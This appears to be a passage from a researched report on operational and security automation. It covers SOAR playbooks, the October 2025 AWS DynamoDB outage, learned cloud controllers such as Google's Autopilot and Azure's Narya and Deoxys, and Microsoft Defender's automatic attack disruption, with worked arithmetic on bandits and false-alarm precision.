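The design may have helped the tools, because the vendors knew the procedures and could write playbooks for exactly those cases, but it also gave the vendors little time, which may have hurt the tools. Only six of the 68 tests were baseline tests, so the comparison with manual work rests on few observations. The results are good evidence that playbooks can speed up familiar tasks, but weak evidence of how large the gain would be in an ordinary SOC.

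Later research suggests that many SOCs lack playbooks that software can execute. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026) reports that most playbooks in use are still prose in Word files, PDFs and internal wikis. Converting them to an executable form takes a lot of time, partly because someone has to decide which tasks to leave to people. Schlette, Empl and colleagues (2024), in *Do You Play It by the Books?*, evaluated 1,217 playbooks and used surveys and interviews. They found ambiguity in how organizations define and adapt playbooks, according to a summary in *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Knowledge* (2025). Akbari Gurabi, Nitz and colleagues (2024), in *Requirements for Playbook-Assisted Cyber Incident Response, Reporting and Automation*, interviewed experts about what a move to machine-readable playbooks would require.

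OASIS expects most shared playbooks to need changes before another organization can run them, so a SOC with a large library of playbooks may automate very little.

### Do playbooks fail on new cases?

A common criticism is that playbooks work only on the cases their authors foresaw. *IC-SECURE* (2023) warns that a SOC's stored response playbooks may be useless against new kinds of alert. *AgentSOC* (2026) criticizes SOAR platforms for running static workflows without evaluating the consequences of their actions. Wu (2024), in *Gartner Says SOAR Is Out*, declares that SOAR products are no longer viable. All three sources promote alternatives: a tool that helps experts generate playbooks, a framework built on AI agents, and a commercial "AI SOC analyst".

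Wu relies on Gartner's 2024 Hype Cycle, a yearly chart of how technologies mature, which rated SOAR as likely to become obsolete before it reached routine use. But D3 Security's *Is SOAR Obsolete?*, from another vendor, attributes SOAR's problems to the work of writing playbooks and says the software that ran them worked well. The rating is therefore poor evidence that playbooks fail against new attacks.

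The criticism is right that a fixed rule contains no tailored response to a case nobody considered, but the rule can still have a sensible default. When the phishing playbook finds an unfamiliar link, it sends the email to an analyst. This takes up the analyst's time and gives the attacker a few more minutes or hours, but the playbook has not taken a wrong action.

The worse failure is to treat a new case as a familiar one. For example, an attacker might take over a colleague's account and send a link to a harmful document on a reputable file-sharing site. The databases may list the site as harmless, and the employee would then be told in step 4 that the email is safe.

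The best independent evidence of brittleness comes from a separate part of the Oak Ridge study. Bridges and colleagues disconnected the test network from the internet and started a malware investigation with each tool. One tool completed its playbook and its ticket, with warnings about the failed lookups. Three stalled partway, one without an error message. Another finished but gave a wrong result, and the last, which ran in the cloud, could not start its playbook.

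The playbooks in this test failed because something around them had changed, not because the malware was new. In TechTarget's *Is SOAR dead or alive?*, Gartner analyst Kevin Schmidt similarly calls SOAR code "sometimes very brittle" because its connections to other tools need continual maintenance, which gets harder when the people who understand them leave. There is decent evidence that playbooks break when their surroundings change, but it is much less clear how often a new attack defeats a well-maintained playbook.

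Defenders of playbooks cite their predictability, auditability and low cost. Thomas Kinsella, a co-founder of the automation company Tines, told TechTarget that an AI agent should not handle an alert that has a known playbook, although it could help judge an alert of uncertain severity. Cody Cornell, who runs the automation vendor Swimlane, said that conventional automation costs much less than AI tokens, the units of text that language model providers charge for. Matt Rodriguez, of the consultancy Phoenix Cyber, said that his firm's most successful SOAR clients saw a return of five times their investment. All three sell or install automation, so their claims about cost warrant as much caution as the critics' claims.

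If a playbook locks an account by mistake, an auditor can find the condition that caused the lockout and an engineer can change it, so the argument from predictability doesn't depend on a vendor's word. However, *SoK* (2026), a review of factors that affect incident response, finds that standard procedures make operations predictable but can also keep analysts from acting beyond them.

Both sides could be right about different alerts. A playbook suits a frequent task with a clear test for success, while an unusual intrusion needs a person or system that can decide what to investigate next. In a USENIX conference talk, the FBAR team took a similar view of server maintenance, saying that a simple approach covers many cases and people take over when the automation fails.

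### The AWS outage of October 2025

Automation that follows fixed rules can also fail on a large scale. At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, a fault in the automation at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, started an outage in its Northern Virginia region. The main disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m. the next day.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to software that manages DNS records for DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services depend on. DNS translates internet names into the numeric addresses of machines. DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, and software updates them frequently as machines fail and capacity is added.

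A program called the DNS Planner monitored the health and capacity of the load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. It regularly produced a plan for where each endpoint, a name that customers' programs connect to, should send its traffic. Three other programs, the DNS Enactors, ran in separate groups of data centers and applied the plans to one endpoint after another. Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the one already in place.

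The failure happened in five steps:

1. One Enactor passed this check, then met unusually long delays at several endpoints.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor started a clean-up to delete plans much older than the one it had just applied.
4. At about the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. Its earlier check was now out of date.
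5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and this removed every address for the endpoint.

This fault is a race condition, in which the result depends on the order in which programs finish. The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand.

Customers' programs and AWS's own services could no longer find DynamoDB. By 12:38 a.m., engineers had identified DNS as the source, and by 2:25 a.m. they had restored the DNS records. But by then the fault had disrupted EC2, the service that rents out virtual machines. EC2's management software holds a lease on each physical server and renews it with a check every few minutes. The checks depended on DynamoDB, so the leases had been expiring since the outage began. Virtual machines already running continued to work, but EC2 could not start new ones on servers without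 a lease.

When DynamoDB returned, the management software tried to renew the leases across the region. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and every retry added to the queue. AWS had no runbook for this situation, or in its words "no established operational recovery procedure", so engineers had to work out a repair during the outage. After several attempts, they limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and by 5:28 a.m. every server had a lease again.

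The recovery then caused a third problem. EC2 was starting virtual machines faster than another system could send them their network settings. Load balancer health checks alternately failed and passed, even where the equipment was healthy, and software kept removing the equipment from DNS and restoring it. The extra work slowed the checks and triggered an automatic failover, which took more capacity out of service. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned the failover off, and the healthy capacity returned to service.

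The outage affected most AWS services in the region, according to InfoQ (2025). *AWS Outage* (heise online, 2025) reports that the messaging service Signal was down for hours and that Amazon's video and music streaming also failed. Callers to companies that use AWS's call-center service heard busy tones or silence. AWS customers could not open support cases for almost three hours because a faulty account system blocked legitimate users. Some data warehouses were unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on October 21.

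AWS turned off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also announced a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove after failed health checks, similar in purpose to the capacity check in Facebook's repair system.

AWS's account of the failure describes no learned decisions. The Enactors could only apply and delete DNS plans, but one wrong deletion cut off a database that much of the region relied on. Counting the actions available to a system can therefore badly understate its embedded leverage, which also depends on how many other systems rely on what it controls.

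## Trained models that set cloud capacity and repair machines

Cloud providers also put trained models inside control loops that change production systems without human approval. A model in such a loop can forecast something for a fixed rule to act on, such as the next few minutes of traffic, set a number that a rule uses, such as a program's memory limit, or choose the action itself.

| What the model supplies | Example | What people still write |
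|---|---|---|
| A forecast | The chance that a server will soon fail | The steps that follow a bad forecast |
| A parameter | A program's memory limit, in Google's Autopilot | The cost of setting it too high or too low |
| An action | A repair plan for a failing server, in Microsoft's Narya | The list of plans |

### Forecasts that feed a fixed rule

Predictive autoscaling gives an ordinary scaling rule a forecast of demand instead of the current reading. Suppose each copy of a web service handles 100 requests a second and takes five minutes to start. At 8:50 a.m. the service receives 300 requests a second, so a reactive rule runs three copies. A model trained on previous weeks forecasts 600 requests a second for 8:55. Given that forecast, the same rule starts three more copies immediately. If the forecast is too high, the extra copies sit idle, and if it is too low, customers wait. Adding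 a forecast does not guarantee better results, as HEAT's many violations on Sock Shop show.

Azure, Microsoft's cloud, has used forecasts in the same way for failing hardware. Microsoft's *Improving Azure virtual machine resiliency with predictive ML and live migration* (2018) describes a server with five virtual machines and a disk that a model predicted would fail. Eleven minutes after the forecast, software began live migration, which copies a running virtual machine to another server and pauses it only for the final switch. The pauses lasted between 0.1 and 1.6 seconds. About four hours later, the disk failed a stress test.

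A forecast is useful only if something acts on it. *Predictive and Adaptive Failure Mitigation to Avert Production Cloud VM Interruptions* (Levy, Yao and colleagues, 2020) describes an Azure server that a model gave a 70% chance of failing. Nobody had connected the forecast to an action, so the server kept its 16 virtual machines and received another. It crashed 31 hours later. All 17 virtual machines were offline for well over an hour, until the control software stopped trying to restart the server and recreated them elsewhere.

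Azure's engineers first wrote a single plan for all servers that a trained model predicted would fail. Jeffrey He's *Advancing failure prediction and mitigation* describes its five steps. Software stopped placing new virtual machines on the server and moved off as many existing ones as it could by live migration. It then waited several days for customers to shut down some of the rest, forced the remainder onto other servers, and took the server out of service for tests. The steps were the same whether a disk was failing or the prediction was a false alarm.

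Microsoft also built Resource Central, a general platform for serving predictions, and installed it on all Azure compute clusters. Other software sends it details such as a server's fault code and number of virtual machines, and receives a trained model's output. Resource Central does not itself change anything in production, so its authority is no more than L0 on Zhao and colleagues' scale. The effect of a prediction depends on the program that requested it.

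Rules can also turn small forecasting errors into large problems. *A Performance Analyzer for a Public Cloud's ML-Augmented VM Allocator* (2025) examines production software that combines trained models with hand-written rules to place virtual machines on servers. Predictions that are too high waste capacity, while those that are too low overload servers and force live migrations, which use network bandwidth and can congest a data center. The analyzer searches for the realistic combinations of prediction errors that would do the most damage, because replaying past traffic cannot cover every order in which virtual machines might arrive. Its developers argue that the dangerous cases arise when adequate models interact with each other and with the rules around them, so testing each model's accuracy separately would miss them.

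A forecast also has to arrive at a useful time. *Argus* (2026) tests this on spot machines, spare capacity that a provider sells cheaply but can take back at short notice. The experiment ran a synthetic training job, killed it at random intervals, and compared four ways of deciding when to save its progress: never, at fixed intervals, on a two-minute warning, or on a model's forecast. Across the 80 runs, the average time between interruptions was set at values from two minutes to half an hour. The two-minute warning stopped helping when interruptions came about every two minutes. The forecasting policy aimed to act ten minutes ahead, and at one rate where interruptions came much less than ten minutes apart, it completed only one of five runs cleanly. The test was small and local, but it shows that saving at fixed intervals can compete with using a model.

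### Google's Autopilot

Every program on Google's internal cloud has a limit on the processor time and memory it may use. Borg, the system that runs these programs, can kill one that exceeds its memory limit (an out-of-memory, or OOM, event). Engineers who set limits by hand therefore tend to ask for more than their programs need. Borg reserves the unused part, called slack, so most of it is wasted.

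Rzadca, Findeisen and colleagues (2020), in *Autopilot*, describe the software that took over this task for much of Google's fleet. A job in Borg consists of one or more tasks, usually identical copies of a program. Autopilot sets their limits in four stages:

1. A monitoring system records each task's usage about once a second and summarizes it every five minutes. For memory, the summary keeps only the peak.
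2. Programs called recommenders calculate a new limit from this history.
3. Autopilot selects a recommender for the job and sends its limit to Borg's central server.
4. Borg finds new places for any tasks that no longer fit on their machines, and a program on each machine applies the limit.

Autopilot can also change the number of tasks, using a CPU target much as the Kubernetes autoscaler does, but Rzadca and colleagues focus on memory.

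Google's standard recommenders are of two kinds. The moving-window recommender is a hand-set statistic. It gives a reading of age τ the weight

w(τ) = 2^(−τ/h)

where h, the half-life, is 48 hours for memory. A two-day-old reading therefore counts half as much as a new one, and a four-day-old reading a quarter as much. For most large jobs, the recommender takes a high percentile (the 98th) of the weighted usage. For jobs that can barely tolerate an OOM, it simply takes the recent peak. It adds a safety margin of 10–15% and then uses the highest recommendation of the past hour, so that limits rise quickly and fall slowly. Engineers chose the half-life, the percentile and the margin. The limits follow each job's usage, but the formula stays the same, so the recommender is responsive without being learned.

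The machine-learning recommender starts from a statement of what a bad limit costs. It runs many small models, each with its own safety margin and its own rate of forgetting old data. At each step, a model tries every possible limit L and picks the one with the lowest value of

w₁ × (readings above L) + w₂ × (readings below L) + w₃ × (1 if L is a change, otherwise 0)

The first term penalizes a limit that is too low, the second penalizes waste, and the third discourages constant adjustment, which could force Borg to move tasks. Suppose that, of 100 memory readings, 60 are at 4 gigabytes, 35 at 6 and 5 at 10. Ignore the third term and set w₂ to 1. Five readings exceed a 6-gigabyte limit and 60 fall below it, so if w₁ is 5, the penalty for that limit is 5 × 5 + 60 = 85. The penalty for a 10-gigabyte limit is 95, so the model picks 6. If w₁ is 10, the penalty for the 6-gigabyte limit rises to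 110 and the model picks 10.

The recommender also keeps a running score of how well each model would have done on the job and uses the limit from the best one, with a penalty for switching. A job with sudden bursts can get a different margin and memory span from a steady job without an engineer tuning either. These choices change with operating data, so the recommender is both learned and adaptive. Google's engineers still control what counts as a good choice by setting the weights, which they do by simulating them on saved records and examining the jobs with the worst results.

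Once Autopilot has measured a job's memory use, it can calculate how well every other limit would have worked, except in the rare cases where the job was cut short by running out of memory. This gives it an unusual advantage for a learning system, because it doesn't have to try bad limits on live programs to identify them.

Rzadca and colleagues compared 20,000 jobs, 5,000 for each way of setting the memory limit. Borg kills a task as soon as it exceeds a hard limit, but kills one that exceeds a soft limit only if the machine runs short of memory.

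| How the memory limit was set | Average slack | OOMs per task per day | Days on which a job was badly hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, hard limit | 60% | 0.069 | 862 |
| By hand, soft limit | 46% | 0.019 | 1,059 |
| Moving window | 31% | 0.002 | 142 |
| Machine learning | 23% | 0.013 | 109 |

(The last column counts days on which a job had more OOMs than four or a seventh of its tasks, whichever was larger.)

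Autopilot uses soft limits, so the second row is the fairest comparison. Slack was 15 percentage points lower with the moving window than with manual limits, and another 8 points lower with machine learning. Most of the saving therefore seems to have come from automating the task with a fixed formula. The learned recommender caused more OOMs than the moving window but fewer bad days. Its designers intended this result, and the recommender allows an occasional OOM in jobs with enough other tasks to absorb the loss.

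The comparison is observational because owners chose whether their large jobs used Autopilot, and jobs with erratic memory use may have stayed on manual limits. To reduce this problem, the researchers also followed 500 jobs that switched in the same month. Average slack fell from 75% to 20%, which freed as much memory as 1,708 machines hold, and the number of days on which a job had any out-of-memory errors fell from 348 to 48. Almost all of these jobs went straight from hard manual limits to machine learning, so the result gives little evidence of how much of the gain required learning.

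Jobs under Autopilot accounted for over 48% of resource usage across Google's fleet in 2020. This figure covers every recommender, including the moving window recommender and the custom ones that Google's teams supplied. Rzadca and colleagues do not report the share under the machine-learning recommender alone. Three months after Google introduced the custom option, custom recommenders managed 13% of the fleet's resources. Some were scaling programs that teams had refined by hand over many years.

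The hand-set formula has spread beyond Google. Kubernetes' vertical autoscaler, which sets limits for individual pods, also uses a moving window. The version current in 2020 used a high percentile of the previous 24 hours' memory usage. An organization that lets this autoscaler set its memory limits has automated the decision without machine learning.

### Narya: choosing the repair

Microsoft started using Narya in Azure in June 2019 to replace the five-step plan for failing servers. Narya predicts which servers will fail, then chooses among several plans.

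Rules and a trained model both flag servers that may soon fail. Engineers wrote the 51 rules, one of which flags a server if its processor reports two internal errors within 30 days. The model combines over 2,000 measurements and features, from disk errors to failed attempts to create virtual machines, into a probability that a server will fail within seven days, and flags the server if that probability exceeds 50%. Rules suit clear signals, while the model can pick up weaker patterns and usually gives more warning, with a median of 2.4 days. Together, they were right about 79% of the servers they flagged and caught 51% of the relevant failures. About one flagged server in five therefore didn't have the suspected fault, so a drastic repair for that fault would have been wasted.

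Narya's plans combine a few basic actions. Software can stop placing new virtual machines on the server, avoid placing them there where possible, move virtual machines by live migration, or restart the host's operating system while keeping the virtual machines in memory. It can also disconnect virtual machines and recreate them elsewhere, send the server for tests, or do nothing. Engineers put together the permitted combinations, and Narya chooses only among these because free exploration could hurt customers.

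For some kinds of fault, Narya runs an A/B test, which randomly assigns each flagged server one of the plans with equal probability. If the same fault recurs, the server gets the same plan again. Narya then counts interruptions to the server's virtual machines, including those it moved, for 10 to 30 days. When a statistical test shows that one plan causes fewer interruptions, that plan becomes the standard. The experiments that reached an answer took 12 to 140 days, with a median of about 30.

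An A/B test assigns half of the servers to the worse of two plans until the test ends. A multi-armed bandit, which SmartMemory and COLA also use, becomes more likely to choose the plans that perform better as results come in. Narya uses a version called Thompson sampling, which chooses each plan with a probability equal to the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.

Suppose Narya has migrated virtual machines away from 19 flagged servers, with 39 interruptions, and left 4 alone, with 11 interruptions. It represents its uncertainty about each plan's true rate with a gamma distribution, a curve over positive numbers, whose mean is

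(1 + interruptions) ÷ (1 + servers)

The estimates are 40 ÷ 20 = 2.0 interruptions per server for migration and 12 ÷ 5 = 2.4 for doing nothing. The second curve is wide because it is based on only four servers. For the next server, Narya draws a random value from each curve and uses the plan with the lower value, which is doing nothing about 31% of the time. If the totals later reach 199 interruptions on 99 migrated servers and 119 on 49 left alone, the estimates are still 2.0 and 2.4, but the curves are much narrower and Narya chooses to do nothing only about 6% of the time.

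Narya also gives older results less weight, and almost none after three months, so it can respond if the better plan changes. Levy and colleagues give an example involving storage timeouts. In early 2020, leaving the servers alone seemed slightly better than migration. From late March, migration was consistently better, and the bandit shifted to it, although the engineers did not know what had changed in Azure. Levy and colleagues estimate that this adaptation prevented between 3.7% and 13.9% of the interruptions that a fixed choice would have caused.

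Several fixed rules constrain the bandit. Some plans are off limits for certain faults, and a rate limit keeps Narya from taking too many servers out of use. Until Narya has enough results, it uses the odds of an A/B test. Every plan in a changing environment also gets a minimum share of the servers, 10% on quiet days and 5% on busy ones, so the plan that won 6% of the draws would get 10% on a quiet day. In simulations without these safeguards, the bandit often settled on a single plan too early, sometimes the worst one available.

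Levy and colleagues reported that Narya, after 15 months in production, had cut interruptions by 26% compared with the five-step plan. The figure comes from nine experiments in March 2020 and covers only interruptions caused by the hardware failures Narya targets. Choosing the best available plan every time would have cut these interruptions by about 35%. Customers still had many interruptions. In one case, Narya moved nine virtual machines off a server with a bad disk, but the server failed the next day and the 15 still on it had to restart.

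The 26% is also a poor measure of what learning contributed, since it pools A/B tests with bandits. Judging by their labels, eight of the nine experiments dealt with specific fault codes or expert rules and only one with the trained model's forecasts. In one A/B test, Narya compared forced migration at the end of the waiting period with returning the server to normal use. Returning the server to use worked better, so engineers changed a configuration setting to make that the fixed rule for every such server. Levy and colleagues separately estimate, from logged results rather than a live test, that using bandits instead of A/B tests for all the experiments running in February and March 2020 would have cut interruptions by 14.4%.

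### The cost of learning on live systems

A bandit makes one choice per server, but reinforcement learning in general trains software by trial and error over a sequence of choices. At each step, the learner reads the state of a system, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a score for the result. In autoscaling, the state might be the current load and response times, and the action might be to set a new number of replicas or a new memory limit. The reward might favor high utilization and acceptable response times. The learner looks for a policy, a mapping from states to actions, that earns the most reward over time.

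Qiu, Mao and colleagues, in *AWARE* (2023), tested FIRM, a reinforcement-learning autoscaler from earlier research, on 16 kinds of workload. They used a cluster of five servers and replayed traffic recorded in Azure. They trained FIRM in episodes of 100 steps.

The first problem was exploration. An untrained policy has to try actions to learn which are bad, and it may add and remove capacity in quick succession. Training one on a live website would expose customers to its mistakes. During the first 100 episodes, FIRM caused about 56 times as many SLO violations as a rule-based autoscaler and used the processors less efficiently. Even in episodes 301 to 400, it caused about ten times as many violations.

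Training in a simulator avoids this problem, but the policy may then do badly on the real system. A trained policy can also become outdated. When Qiu and colleagues moved trained policies to a different application, the average reward fell by 45.6%, and recovery took around 230 episodes. Changing only the amount of traffic for the same application reduced the reward by about 20%, and recovery took around 100 episodes. A fixed CPU target also suits some workloads better than others, but an engineer can change it in a minute.

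AWARE, a framework by Qiu and colleagues, reduces these problems in three ways. First, the ordinary Kubernetes autoscalers make the scaling decisions while the learner trains on the results, and the learner takes over only when it earns as much reward as they do. This cut SLO violations during training by a factor of 16.9, but it requires a competent fixed rule, which is the kind of software the learner is meant to replace. Second, another model learns to recognize similar workloads, which made adapting to a new workload 5.5 times faster than with the previous method. Third, AWARE monitors rewards continuously and restarts training if they fall below a target.

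Autopilot and Narya largely avoid the problem by keeping the decision small, so neither had to learn a long sequence of actions from scratch. Autopilot can calculate how well limits it never tried would have worked, and Narya chooses from a short list of plans that engineers consider safe.

### From Narya to Azure's current system

Even when a system experiments only with plans from a safe list, some customers' virtual machines are on the servers that get the worse plan. *DEOXYS* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) presents a Microsoft system that learns from past records instead. Deoxys acts later than Narya, once a server has stopped responding and hasn't recovered by itself within a set time. It then chooses between restarting the server with its virtual machines in place and redeploying them on other servers, which uses spare capacity.

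Past records can mislead because the old policy did not choose actions at random. If it restarted mainly servers with bad faults, restarting will look worse than it is. Deoxys corrects for this with double machine learning. One model predicts downtime from a server's diagnostic signals, such as its error code and the number of virtual machines, and a second predicts which action the old policy would have chosen. Deoxys then fits a third model to the differences between those predictions and what actually happened. If downtime was shorter than predicted in cases where the old policy unexpectedly redeployed, redeployment probably helped. The third model estimates, for each failure, how much longer or shorter the downtime would be with redeployment than with a restart.

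Deoxys first trained on 20,218 failures from one month. Microsoft retrains it every week and installs the new version only if it does better on recent data. Its mapping does not change between updates, so it is learned but does not adapt while running.

Hand-written rules can override the model. If the estimate is close to zero and very uncertain, which happens in about 2.3% of cases, Deoxys uses the old policy. In a separate test, this fallback reduced the interruption rate by 18.1%. If redeployment would save only a little downtime, Deoxys restarts the server to preserve capacity. If the same server has failed more than ten times in ten days, Deoxys redeploys regardless of the model's recommendation and requests a human investigation.

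Microsoft tested Deoxys against the old policy from February to June 2023 in 23 regions. The old policy handled 845 failures and Deoxys handled 802. Average downtime was 53% lower with Deoxys, and the interruption rate was 49.5% lower. The test included only failures with no obvious diagnosis, which were 55% of the total.

In a smaller group of 106 failures, Microsoft redeployed the virtual machines every time, and Deoxys had only 24% less downtime than this simple rule. Together, the two comparisons imply that always redeploying would have cut downtime by roughly 38% compared with the old policy, which waited for a set period, tried a restart and then waited again. Much of the 53% reduction may therefore reflect the old policy's caution. Microsoft did not adopt constant redeployment because it needs too much spare capacity. Deoxys found most of the cases in which a restart would be enough,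 although 106 failures are too few to measure its advantage precisely.

Zhang and colleagues compared Deoxys with Narya only in a simulator, where Deoxys had 25% less downtime. Both systems had to handle servers that had already failed, which Narya was not built to do, so the comparison doesn't show that Deoxys would predict or prevent failures better than Narya.

Microsoft's current system, Azure Failure Prediction & Detection (AFPD), became operational in 2024 and builds on Narya. *Azure’s shift-left solution for preventing workload downtime* (Ozturk, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) describes how it combines prediction, repair and customer warnings in one process. AFPD uses rules and models to flag a server, then stops placing new virtual machines on it and moves the existing ones if they are eligible for live migration. Otherwise, it tells customers up to seven days ahead to redeploy. Technicians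 then receive the server with a fault code that indicates what to test, and AFPD can have a spare part waiting.

AFPD keeps A/B tests and ordinary bandits and adds contextual bandits, which base each choice on the features of the case. Narya's bandit learned separately for each kind of fault and could not transfer what it learned between them. A contextual bandit can learn, for example, that migration works well on lightly loaded servers for several kinds of fault.

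Ozturk and colleagues write that AFPD has reduced the number of reboots "further" by over 36%. "Further" suggests a comparison with the systems AFPD replaced, but they give neither the baseline nor the period. Narya's 26% is the reduction in interruptions from certain hardware failures, compared with the five-step plan, so the two percentages can't be added or used to show that the newer learner is better. AFPD also covers more kinds of failure, including some software faults, and combines detection, repair and spare parts. Any of these differences could have reduced reboots even if the learned decisions were no better.

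Other recent repair systems use fixed workflows, or at least are not described as using a learned model. *SIGMA* (2025) describes a platform for training AI models on newly introduced hardware in Azure. Faulty servers used to wait days while one team filed a ticket and another checked the fault and arranged a repair. The platform now isolates a faulty server immediately and, if the hardware fault cannot be corrected, opens a ticket with the diagnostic data attached. Once Azure has moved the virtual machine to another server, the platform tests the replacement and assigns it new work only if it passes. This part of the platform is an automated runbook, although the paper's title describes the platform as "AI-empowered".

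*Orchestrating Cross-Layer Anomaly Detection and Mitigation to Address Gray Failures* presents Panacea, which handles faults that slow down or disrupt customers' programs while the server still appears healthy. Panacea combines signals from servers, virtual machines and applications, and can make repairs at any of those levels. It runs on millions of hosts, a larger deployment than most learned systems in the research literature have, but its abstract mentions no trained model. Like Autopilot's 48%, the number of hosts doesn't measure how many decisions a trained model makes.

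## Trained detectors that trigger security actions

Security teams also use trained models in software that acts without approval. The model usually only scores an event, such as a login or a newly opened file, for how likely it is to be malicious. If the score passes a threshold that people set, the software takes a predetermined action.

### From a score to an action

Developers of a program that protects laptops from malware can train a classifier on files that analysts have labeled malicious or harmless. When an employee opens a new file, the classifier converts the file's features, such as the system functions it calls, into a score between 0 and 1. If the developers set the threshold at 0.95, the program quarantines a file that scores 0.97 so that it cannot run.

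Only the file scoring is learned; people chose the threshold and wrote the quarantine routine. The decision still counts as learned because the score determines whether a file is quarantined.

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and gives high scores to departures from it. It doesn't need examples of attacks, so it can catch an attack that nobody has labeled, but it may also flag an employee who logs in from a hotel.

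Many detectors use no machine learning. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes two open-source intrusion detectors, Snort and Suricata, that by default rely mostly on signatures, which are written descriptions of known attacks. The platforms that gather a security operations center's records rely mainly on signatures, thresholds and correlation rules. If an alert from one of these signatures or rules starts a playbook that blocks an address, every step from event to action follows fixed rules.

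### The arithmetic of false alarms

Suppose an organization records 1,000,000 events a day, of which 100 are malicious, and its detector catches 99% of the malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The detector will flag 99 malicious events and about 1,000 harmless ones (0.1% of 999,900). If every flag triggered an action such as an account lockout, only about 9% of those actions would be correct.

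The share of actions that are correct is called precision. With m malicious events, n harmless events, a detection rate d and a false alarm rate f,

precision = d·m ÷ (d·m + f·n)

Because benign events far outnumber attacks, the false alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. Catching all 100 attacks would add only one correct action a day. To reach 99% precision, the detector would have to cut its false alarms to one a day, a thousandth of the present rate. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. On a day with ten malicious events, about 1% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

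Engineers can raise a detector's threshold, which reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more attacks. They can also require several detectors to agree. The figures below are invented, but the arithmetic is correct.

| Condition for acting | Correct actions | False actions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector, as above | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Higher threshold: 60% detection, 0.001% false alarms | 60 | 10 | 86% |
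| Two independent detectors, each as above, both flag the event | 98 | 1 | 99% |

The option in the last row has almost no downside if the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but in practice their mistakes often coincide. For example, an administrator doing emergency maintenance at midnight from a new laptop may trigger both.

How much precision an action needs depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a wrong action does a tenth as much harm as a correct one prevents, the single detector's 1,000 false actions do slightly more harm than its 99 correct ones prevent. If the action is easy to undo and a mistake does only a thousandth as much harm as a correct action prevents, the same detector is well worth using. Security teams therefore tend to let software act without review only when its confidence is very high or the action is reversible, and preferably both.

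### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft Defender is a suite of products that protects a company's devices, accounts, email and cloud applications. Its automatic attack disruption feature contains attacks in progress without waiting for an analyst. According to Microsoft's documentation, Defender combines signals from the separate products into a single incident, identifies the devices and accounts the attacker controls, and then contains or disables them.

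In one case Microsoft describes, an attacker had taken over an employee's email account and used lookalike addresses to send new payment instructions. Defender detected an unfamiliar sign-in, a new inbox rule, and an email that the sender deleted immediately after sending. Any one of these could be innocent, but together they raised the confidence of the detection enough for Defender to disable the account.

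The models that produce these verdicts include boosted decision trees, neural networks, graph models and small language models. Microsoft trains and tunes them on activity records from Defender, information about known threats, and customers' past incidents. It tests new detectors in audit mode, then releases them gradually. For the most important machines and accounts, Microsoft uses a separate set of detectors chosen for the threats those assets face.

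Microsoft states that it keeps the precision of containment actions at 99% or higher, based on production data. Microsoft's own models and experts classify the incidents used to calculate this figure. The figure covers only cases in which Defender acted, so it does not measure how many attacks Defender missed. A small error rate can still affect many customers. Cyber Security News, a trade site, reports a Microsoft figure of about 35,000 disrupted incidents a month for one product in the suite. At exactly 99% precision, about 350 of those would be mistakes.

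People wrote the list of possible actions in advance:

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Contain device | Blocks communication with a suspicious device |
| Isolate device (preview) | Cuts a compromised device off from most of the network but keeps its connection to security services |
| Disable user | Suspends the account in the company's directory |
| Contain user | Keeps the account from being used on protected devices without suspending it |
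| Contain IP address (preview) | Blocks an address that belongs to a device Defender does not manage |

Defender takes these actions at L4 on Zhao and colleagues' scale. Security staff can undo any of them, and isolation expires after a time. Administrators can also exempt particular accounts, devices and addresses, although Microsoft advises against it. According to Microsoft's setup guide, attack disruption runs without manual approval even under Defender's "semi" automation setting. To exempt a group of devices, an administrator has to choose "no automated response".

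The guide also warns that other automation could undo Defender's actions. Some companies run a script that regularly checks that every current employee has an active account. The script could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled, while the attacker was still using it.

#### A device isolated in 128 seconds

Microsoft gives a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee had opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker. At 9:23:20, two detection engines raised alerts. At 9:25:02, Defender decided to isolate the device because malicious code was already running on it and there was no sign that the attack had spread. The isolation playbook started 14 seconds later and finished at 9:25:28.

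Most of the 128 seconds therefore went into reaching a verdict, and 12 went into carrying out the action. Microsoft contrasts attack disruption with "static playbooks triggered by individual alerts", yet the final step was a fixed playbook, the same one an analyst would have started by hand. Microsoft does not say whether a trained model or a rule selected isolation from the list of actions.

The case shows that the chain can run quickly on a real network, but the vendor chose the example. The time was measured from the first alert, and according to Microsoft's timeline the file was opened before 9:22. Nobody can know how far the attack would have gone if an analyst had responded ten minutes later.

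#### Reputation scores

Attack disruption also uses scores from TITAN, which estimates whether files, internet addresses, email senders and similar items belong to attackers. *Web Scale Graph Mining for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes how TITAN builds a graph that links organizations, incidents, alerts and the items that appear in them. Each item has a score from 0 (harmless) to 1 (malicious), and unknown items start at 0.5. Known items get their starting scores from experts, detection rules and the experience of other customers.

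TITAN then spreads the scores through the graph. In each round, it replaces each item's score with the weighted average of its neighbors' scores, except that starting scores of at least 0.9 or at most 0.1 stay fixed. For example, if an unknown address has equally strong links to three alerts that score 1, 1 and 0.4, its score becomes 0.8. Links weaken with age at rates that Microsoft's engineers set, and a link to an internet address lasts at most 12 hours because attackers change addresses often. A final step adjusts the scores so they can be read as probabilities.

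TITAN reruns on new data every hour, so an address that looked harmless in the morning can score high by the afternoon without anyone editing a rule. TITAN is therefore adaptive in the same narrow sense as SmartMemory, but it cannot add an action to Defender's list.

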